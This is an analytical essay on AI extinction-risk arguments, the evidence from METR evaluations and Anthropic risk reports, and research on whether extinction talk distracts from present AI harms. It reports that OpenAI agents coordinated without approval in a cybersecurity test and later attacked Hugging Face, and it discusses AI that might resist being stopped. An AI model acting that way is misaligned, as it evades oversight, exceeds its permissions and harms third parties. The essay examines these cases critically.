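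El Louadi (2025) defended the sceptical case in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, which examined two 2025 works predicting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. He argued that nobody had yet observed what their reasoning requires: sustained self-improvement, autonomous systems with strategic awareness, or misaligned goals that are both lethal and impossible to correct. This is the best support for Axbom's claim of "no evidence", although it came two and a half years after the chart.

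A year later, parts of El Louadi's case look weaker. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has models attempt tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's length by how long the people took. In its original results, the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. They had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models did worse where success takes judgement. METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical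 arguments.

METR also examined whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz wrote that full self-improvement might be less than a year away, and thinks that such a rapid change would probably kill everyone.

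There are good reasons for more caution. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators explain that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Faster research with AI's help is still some way from an AI that builds its successors alone, but it is a sign of the process that El Louadi thought nobody had seen.

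There is less evidence on whether people can contain these systems. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had coordinated with one another in ways nobody had approved. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's account of the risk from misalignment in its models. The review was fairly light and relied solely on the company's internal report, without the access Anthropic later described for independent evaluators, so it could not be a full outside check.

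In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

None of this yields a reliable probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions estimates from leading researchers of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Fortune reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. These are informed guesses, and Axios rightly notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Axbom could have written that nobody has shown the whole chain of events to be likely, which would still be true. His claim of "no evidence" was too strong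 in 2023, when there was already a serious argument but much less evidence to test it against, and it is harder to defend now.

### Are all the harms under human control?

In the post that introduced the chart, Axbom wrote, "All the harms are human-made and hence are under human control." He meant this as encouragement, because people can talk about the harms they cause, demand transparency from manufacturers and reduce the damage. This is true of most of the harms on the chart. For example, a company can pay its content moderators properly or stop using a biased hiring tool.

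But the conclusion he draws with "hence" doesn't follow. People cause oil spills and release invasive species, and often can't undo either. Those who worry about losing control of AI think a sufficiently capable system could also be impossible to undo, and might work against attempts to stop it. An article from the research institute Brookings quotes the line that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Axbom assumes an answer to that question, so his premise gives no reason to reject the fear. Brookings also recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks, so someone can take the question seriously and still have priorities fairly close to his.

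Axbom may hold on to the claim that every harm is controllable because he wants to hold makers responsible, and "we couldn't control it" sounds like an excuse. But makers can be responsible for harm they couldn't control. If someone keeps a tiger at home and it escapes, the owner is to blame for keeping an animal he couldn't control. Axbom could give up the claim without weakening his argument about accountability.

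His own work gives him reasons to do so. In the chart's commentary he writes that companies sometimes lose their understanding of how their code works as a whole, and that even the makers of the tools largely don't know what personal data might turn up in future output. He also lists *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* as further reading. The paper is about security problems, not machines taking over, but it fits poorly with the claim that all the harms are under human control.

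The same assumption is visible in *Förklaringsmodell för ansvar och påverkan inom AI-driven utveckling*, a Swedish diagram from October 2023 that models responsibility and impact in AI development. In it, Axbom (2023) asks who builds the systems, who owns them, who takes part in decisions, who benefits, who loses and who is forgotten. These are the right questions to ask about a biased hiring tool, but all six are about people. Someone who relied on them alone would never ask whether a system might act against the wishes of everyone involved.

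On a more generous reading, he may have meant only that people still decide what to build and release. The signatories of the pause letter would agree, since they asked laboratories to stop while they still could. Unlike him, they think people might lose that choice.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that superintelligence would be dangerous even if people kept lasting control of it. He sees the basic danger as the power it would give people and the ease with which they could then create dangerous technologies, so even an obedient system could help someone cause a catastrophe. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. Axbom had raised a similar worry on a smaller scale in March 2023, when he included chemical weapons in his list of harms.

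## Does talk of extinction take attention from present harms?

Talk of extinction probably doesn't make the public care less about the harm AI already does, but its effect on lawmakers is much less certain. According to the distraction argument, attention to extinction risk reduces the attention or resources given to present harms. This could happen in four ways. People might worry less about present harms, or journalists might cover them less. Funders and researchers might move to other problems. Lawmakers might write rules for imagined future systems and neglect the ones already on sale. Critics of the warnings now rely mostly on the effect on lawmakers.

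Axbom makes three of these claims on his chart, about the public, the press and lawmakers, but gives no measurements to support them. He makes no claim about research money or staff.

Most people who made the argument in 2023 didn't explain how the distraction would work. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* at least pointed out that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. That is true, but warnings about extinction could take attention from subjects unrelated to AI rather than from AI's present harms, or lead people who had never thought about AI to its other problems.

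### The survey experiments

The claim about the public is the best tested. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran all three in 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

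Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and thought those harms were more likely.

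The table shows how the extinction headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses, and a result with a p-value below 0.05 is usually treated as more than chance.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment (scale) | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Study 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Study 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
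| Capability | Study 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Study 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Study 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Study 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Study 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If reading about extinction distracted people from present harms, the changes in the table would be negative, but only the one from Study 2 is. It is the largest change in the table and only just misses the threshold, so it deserves some attention. It didn't reappear in Study 3, which was larger, but Study 3 used only Americans, while half the participants in Study 2 were British. The only clear result is in the opposite direction. In Study 1, people who read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm too.

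The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, and Hoes said in a University of Zurich announcement that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. Some defenders of the warnings have been less careful. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

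There are three reasons not to go that far. Participants saw the headlines once and answered straight away, whereas Axbom complained about months of news. They came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and the researchers balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. Participants could also rate themselves as worried about everything at once, while a voter or an editor has to choose. A ranking would test that choice better, and Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two experiments, but they based their verdict on the ratings.

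Other research suggests that extinction does not interest most people very much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote that campaigns built on existential risk had not produced lasting public engagement. If so, talk of extinction did not draw much public attention away from present harms, at least until 2025.

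### Money, followers and news coverage

The evidence on resources is much rougher. A lot of it comes from a 2023 online forum post by someone who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the safety side. The post compared five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants, and the history of environmentalism.

Grants are the most concrete evidence. In August 2023, after that spring's warnings, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. DAIR, Gebru's institute, received $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier $1 million over three years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work on current harms.

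Advocates such as Bender gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings than before. Google searches for most ethics advocates and organisations held steady or rose. In the author's simple statistical model, more interest in existential risk went with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, while the effect for most other topics was indistinguishable from zero. The author admitted that the model probably left out other causes.

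The comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. Few environmentalists call climate change a distraction from habitat loss, but the author suspected this was because few of them care only about present damage. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 was some evidence for the critics' view, since three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers replied that existing international and national processes were better suited to bias and misinformation.

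All of this covers less than a year, and ChatGPT had just raised public interest in AI generally. Ethics groups could have gained money and followers but still gained less than they would have without the talk of extinction. So the post is good evidence that support for their work did not collapse, but weak evidence against a smaller loss.

The author later decided that the question wasn't important, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. This is only partly right, because someone who thinks extinction is a real danger still has a reason to find out whether warning about it damages other work, and to change the warning if it does.

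Critics can point to a sum far larger than the Ford grants. Loi and colleagues note that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which means making systems pursue the goals people intend. This took money from work on present harms only if the foundation would otherwise have spent some of it on bias or privacy, and it might just as easily have spent the money on malaria nets.

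The claim about the press is the least tested. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Jecker suggested that news outlets seeking clicks prefer stories of distant disaster to stories of present harm. This is plausible but only an impression. A researcher could check it by measuring what share of AI coverage was about biased or fraudulent uses of AI before and after the spring of 2023.

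### How Swoboda and colleagues judge the argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument as premises and a conclusion in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They say very little academic work states such objections rigorously. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so he isn't a neutral judge, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

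In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, and it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation. It leads companies to steer public debate towards the future, and politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so they ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

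Their strongest arguments are about causes. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that, and it probably increased worry about extinction as well. Executives have a great deal of influence over AI policy, but money and power are enough to explain it. Tobacco and energy executives had such influence too, and they usually played down their industries' risks.

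Their evidence that companies and politicians still deal with present harms is weaker. They cite Google's chief executive, who called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature. But a company will apologise for an embarrassing product whatever it tells legislators in private. They also cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians could attend to present harms while people were talking about extinction, but not that they did so as much as they would have otherwise. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

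Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported", but they accept that there could be some distraction. For example, a regulator might have to choose between making companies remove biased material from their training data and a measure against loss of control, and removing the material might do nothing to prevent loss of control. Their conclusion is fair given the evidence they had, but "unsupported" is weaker than "false", and a claim about what happens between companies and legislators is hard to support from public records.

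### What a survey of the public would miss

The critics' best reply is that the distraction happens among a small number of powerful people. If a company persuaded twenty legislators to worry about superintelligence and leave its hiring software alone, Hoes and Gilardi could survey another ten thousand members of the public without detecting it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise interprets the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but says they leave open who sets the agenda, who gets funding and what regulators look at.

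Kayser-Bril (2026) tries to show such an effect in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He also uses the tobacco industry as an example, but draws the opposite lesson. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI companies, he argues, talk about a far greater future harm to make present ones look small. He points out that a 2021 European Commission document on AI risks never mentioned societal collapse. In September 2023, the Commission's president repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. He says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

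The order of events fits his theory, but it also fits other explanations. Companies lobbied against the Act for ordinary commercial reasons, and European politicians worried about falling behind America and China. Some lawmakers were also wary of being distracted. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not draw policymakers' attention away from more immediate issues, though it accepted that catastrophe couldn't be ruled out.

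Loi and colleagues give a more specific example. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz with the American senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement was a real channel of influence, but it doesn't show that any bill changed as a result.

They also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for business. If AI stays controllable, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter, so companies can pay for safety research without giving anything up. This is a good criticism of companies that only fund safety research. It doesn't apply to people who want to halt or slow development, because a halt would cost the companies a great deal.

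The physicist Tobias Osborne has described how the warnings might weaken accountability. In an essay reported in Business Insider's *Focusing on future AI doom lets companies dodge responsibility today, professor says*, he argued that the industry is already doing measurable harm to the low-paid workers who label its data and the artists whose work it takes. He told the reporter that companies that present themselves as guardians against catastrophe get treated as "national-security actors rather than product vendors", so governments allow them secrecy and subsidies and hesitate to hold them liable.

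This version of the distraction argument is probably the most worth testing, because its prediction is specific. If it is right, courts and regulators will be more lenient with AI companies than with other firms whose products cause similar harm, and most lenient with those that warn loudest. Osborne doesn't make this comparison. Business Insider also reports that the American government has been trying to limit state laws on AI and keep national standards "minimally burdensome". That policy frustrates people who fear extinction as much as it frustrates Osborne.

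### Newport, Coxon and the public mood in 2026

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, has attacked the companies' warnings on different grounds. *Dear AI Companies* (Newport, 2026) summarises an opinion piece he wrote for The New York Times after Anthropic published a report on AI systems that improve themselves. He calls such publicity "doom trolling" and compares it to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and adding that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that the companies should stop at once and try to stop everyone else if they believe their warnings, and that otherwise they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of shareholders.

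The comparison is close to Axbom's washing machine, but Newport is mainly complaining about hypocrisy and fear. Someone could agree with him and still believe that the public cares as much as ever about bias. His dilemma also leaves out the possibility that a company sincerely believes in the danger but carries on, because it thinks a more careless rival would take its place or because there is too much money in it. Such a company wouldn't be lying about the risk, even if its excuse is a bad one.

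A reader replying to Newport brought up the fossil fuel companies, which knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks and hid what they knew. Newport wants AI companies to behave like ordinary consumer businesses and say they don't intend to cause existential damage. If the danger is real, a company that followed this advice and kept building would leave the public worse informed.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years and warned that the company was gambling with people's lives. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie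 Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. It is hard to see Coxon's accusation as advertising for Anthropic.

Lichtenberg thinks the public was ready to listen because of a present-day grievance. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates, and local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter. People became angrier about a present harm from AI and more interested in extinction in the same year. A simple distraction theory predicts the opposite. The two concerns could still compete for attention later, for example if senators spend their time on a pause and don't address electricity bills.

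Lichtenberg also mentions a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade", in which people find a belief more plausible because they keep hearing it. This can happen with true or false beliefs, so Coxon's enormous audience is no evidence that he is right.

### Liability as a measure for both

Osborne wants governments to apply existing product liability and duty-of-care law to AI. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures someone. A duty of care requires reasonable precautions against harm a company could foresee. A court can apply either without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. The pause letter also asked for liability for harm from AI, so people on opposite sides of this dispute want much the same thing.

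In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport called the conduct behind the attack negligent and took it as a sign of "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Someone who fears extinction might see the same attack as an early loss of control. A court could ignore that disagreement and ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions. The injured party might even be able to cite a company's public warnings as evidence that the company foresaw the danger.

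Loi and colleagues accept that accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other, but say this fails when longtermists treat existential risk as categorically more important. That ranking is a serious obstacle to dividing a research budget. It matters less for liability, which both sides can support for their own reasons without agreeing on which harm is worse.

Liability would still leave gaps in dealing with both extinction risk and present harms. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages deters least where the possible disaster is largest, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. People who fear that outcome will also want checks before a system is released. With present harms, someone whom a biased system turns down for a job may never learn that a machine made the decision, and so wouldn't know to sue.
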